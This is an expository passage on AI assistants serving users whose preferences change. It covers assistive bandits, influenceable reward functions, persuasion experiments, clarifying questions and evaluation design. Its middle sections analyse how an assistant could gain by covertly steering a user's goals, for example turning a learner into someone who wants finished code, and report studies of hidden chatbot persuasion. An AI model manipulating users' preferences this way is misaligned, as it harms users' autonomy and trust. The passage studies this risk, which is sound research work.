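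This problem is harder to measure with language models than with a sorting program, because users build habits around a model's wording, length and tone as well as its mistakes. Anthropic's data suggest that some useful habits still work after an update. The experienced users had signed up before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and they were still more successful three months after it. But people whose habits stopped working after the update may have left.

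### Users who are still finding out what they want

Most methods for learning what someone wants treat their choices as evidence of settled preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies the case where the person is still learning what they want. In a standard bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing several slot machines. In the assistive version, a robot helps the person choose. The person sees the rewards, but the robot sees only the choices.

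Suppose an assistant can write a weekly report in one of two formats. One satisfies the user 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and at first neither the user nor the assistant knows which is better. If the assistant treats the user's first request as a settled preference and always uses that format, it will end up with the better format half the time, so its reports will satisfy the user 50 per cent of the time on average.

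Now compare two users who each have their own way of finding out:

- A careful user tries each format three times, then keeps the one that worked more often, choosing at random if there is a tie. This picks the better format about 94 per cent of the time, so in the long run about 77 per cent of reports are satisfactory.
- An impulsive user asks for the same format after a good report and switches after a bad one. Working alone, this user has the better format 80 per cent of the time and is satisfied with

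$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$$

of the reports.

The careful user does better alone, but the impulsive user is easier to help. The assistant can tell whether each report worked by seeing whether the impulsive user keeps the format or switches. Each outcome points to the better format with probability 0.8, so the majority of nine outcomes identifies it 98 per cent of the time. If the assistant then keeps using that format, almost 80 per cent of reports will be satisfactory. The careful user's six trials follow a fixed order, so the assistant learns nothing until the user makes a final choice. It can do no better than follow that choice, so the rate stays at 77 per cent.

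Chan and colleagues prove conditions under which a robot can help someone who is still learning, and support the theory with small experiments. Their surprising result, shown in the example, is that a person who does better alone does not always do better with help. The example assumes that the assistant knows how the user reacts to good and bad reports. If the impulsive user sometimes switches out of boredom, the assistant will count some good reports as bad.

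The assistant can also get this information by asking the user whether the last report was useful. It would then learn the careful user's outcomes too, and could keep comparing the formats after that user had settled on one. This is an argument from the model, and it assumes that users answer honestly and can tell whether a report worked.

### Predicting a change and causing it

An assistant that can predict how users change may also learn to change them, much as Hong and colleagues' agents learned to steer their partners in Overcooked. Steering a cook is fairly harmless when both players share a fixed score, but an assistant's user can change their view of what counts as a good result.

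*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every step with one reward function. In the paper's model, the person has a set of possible reward functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for their current preferences, and the AI's actions can change $\theta$. The same step can therefore score well under one set of preferences and badly under another.

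An invented example shows how much the choice of score matters. Somebody wants to learn to program and uses an assistant for ten weeks. They value a week of lessons at 6 points and a week in which the assistant writes the code for them at 2. If they get a week of finished code, though, they lose interest in learning, and from then on they value finished code at 10 points a week and lessons at 0.

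Suppose the assistant maximises the sum of the scores the user would give each week,

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Teaching throughout earns $10 \times 6 = 60$ points, and writing the code throughout earns $2 + 9 \times 10 = 92$. The assistant therefore earns more by turning the learner into someone who no longer wants to learn. LILI, a method that learns to steer a partner toward a convenient strategy, would favor writing the code for the same reason.

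Judging every week by the user's original preferences removes this incentive, since writing the code would earn only 20 points. But if the user gets a new job in the fifth week and needs working code by Friday, this standard still favors lessons, because that is what the user wanted in the first week. The paper compares eight natural ways of defining the AI's goal and finds that each either fails to rule out undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be practical.

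The mathematics shows what an assistant would have an incentive to do, and evidence on persuasion gives some idea of how well it would succeed. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with almost 7,000 people. AI systems changed people's minds more than professional canvassers and champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for a charity. The advantage seems to come from how fast an AI can supply information. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

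Those conversations were openly persuasive, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion in ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

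This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily change its users' political views in secret. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies have not shown up outside them. The 21-point change may also fade, but a lack of visible campaigns is weak evidence about influence meant to go unnoticed.

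The experiment is weaker evidence about the assistant in the programming example. Political subjects come up only now and then, and people already have views to defend, whereas the question of how much of a task to hand over comes up in almost every conversation, and many users may have no firm view about it. The hidden chatbot also followed an instruction to argue, while an agent trained to predict and exploit changes could discover other methods, such as making one option slightly more convenient. Whether such an agent would shift users' habits by more than 1 point is an open question, and the case for worrying about it still rests on reasoning rather than experiment.

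### Asking, announcing, forgetting and testing

The evidence on conversations bears most directly on when an assistant should ask questions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained a small language model on its final answers and on holding back until it had enough information, which raised its accuracy on split tasks from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent. The users were simulated, however, and real users may get tired of questions, so the assistant also needs to estimate how much each question burdens them. If a wrong draft wastes ten minutes and a question takes one, asking is worthwhile when the chance of guessing wrong is above 10 per cent. The same calculation applies to whether a robot should insist or yield.

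Asking works only if the user knows the answer. Somebody who hasn't decided how formal a letter should be may learn more from two short samples than from a question about tone. Chan and colleagues' model supports showing samples in theory, because both the user and the assistant learn from the user's reaction. Questions from the assistant also add to the conversation, which could lower accuracy, as the user's harmless questions did in Chen and colleagues' tests.

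Bansal and colleagues showed that incompatible updates do harm. Announcing a change in behaviour is a natural response, but their result doesn't show that a notice would prevent the harm. The content of the notice probably matters a lot. In the document example, telling users that the program is now 5 points more accurate would give them a reason to check less, while telling them that it now sometimes misreads typed documents would help them find the ten new mistakes. A developer can write the second kind of notice only after comparing the old and new versions case by case, which the compatibility penalty also requires.

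An assistant that remembers its users needs a way to drop old information. Agents that track a changing partner discount evidence by age, but age is a poor guide in a conversation. A user who said in the first message that they were vegan is still vegan in the twentieth, while a price from two messages ago may already be out of date. Laban and colleagues found that models already give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. When a user states a change, the assistant should replace the old value and keep everything else. Discounting by age makes more sense for preferences the assistant has only inferred, such as a liking for short replies, because users rarely announce when these change.

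Current models have difficulty replacing an earlier request with a new one, as their errors after rejected suggestions show. Chen and colleagues trained four models on full conversations to match the answers the models gave when they received the current request in a single message. Average accuracy rose from 40 to 51 per cent. But when the user had rejected a change, the method did no better than ordinary training on correct answers (38.6 per cent compared with 39.1). Restating the current request also helps. An assistant could show the restatement to the user for correction, but none of these studies tested this with people.

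Tests should include users who change, some of them real people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds. That would reveal whether the simulated users are too cooperative, but each of their participants had instructions for a single task and little reason to develop a habit or a new goal.

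To test how users change, researchers would need people to bring their own task and return to it over several sessions. They could update the assistant halfway through for some people, as Bansal and colleagues did, and leave it unchanged for the rest. They could also ask everyone after each session what they now wanted, and compare the answers with what the assistant had recorded. Comparing people who used different assistants would then show whether their goals had drifted in a direction that suited their assistant.
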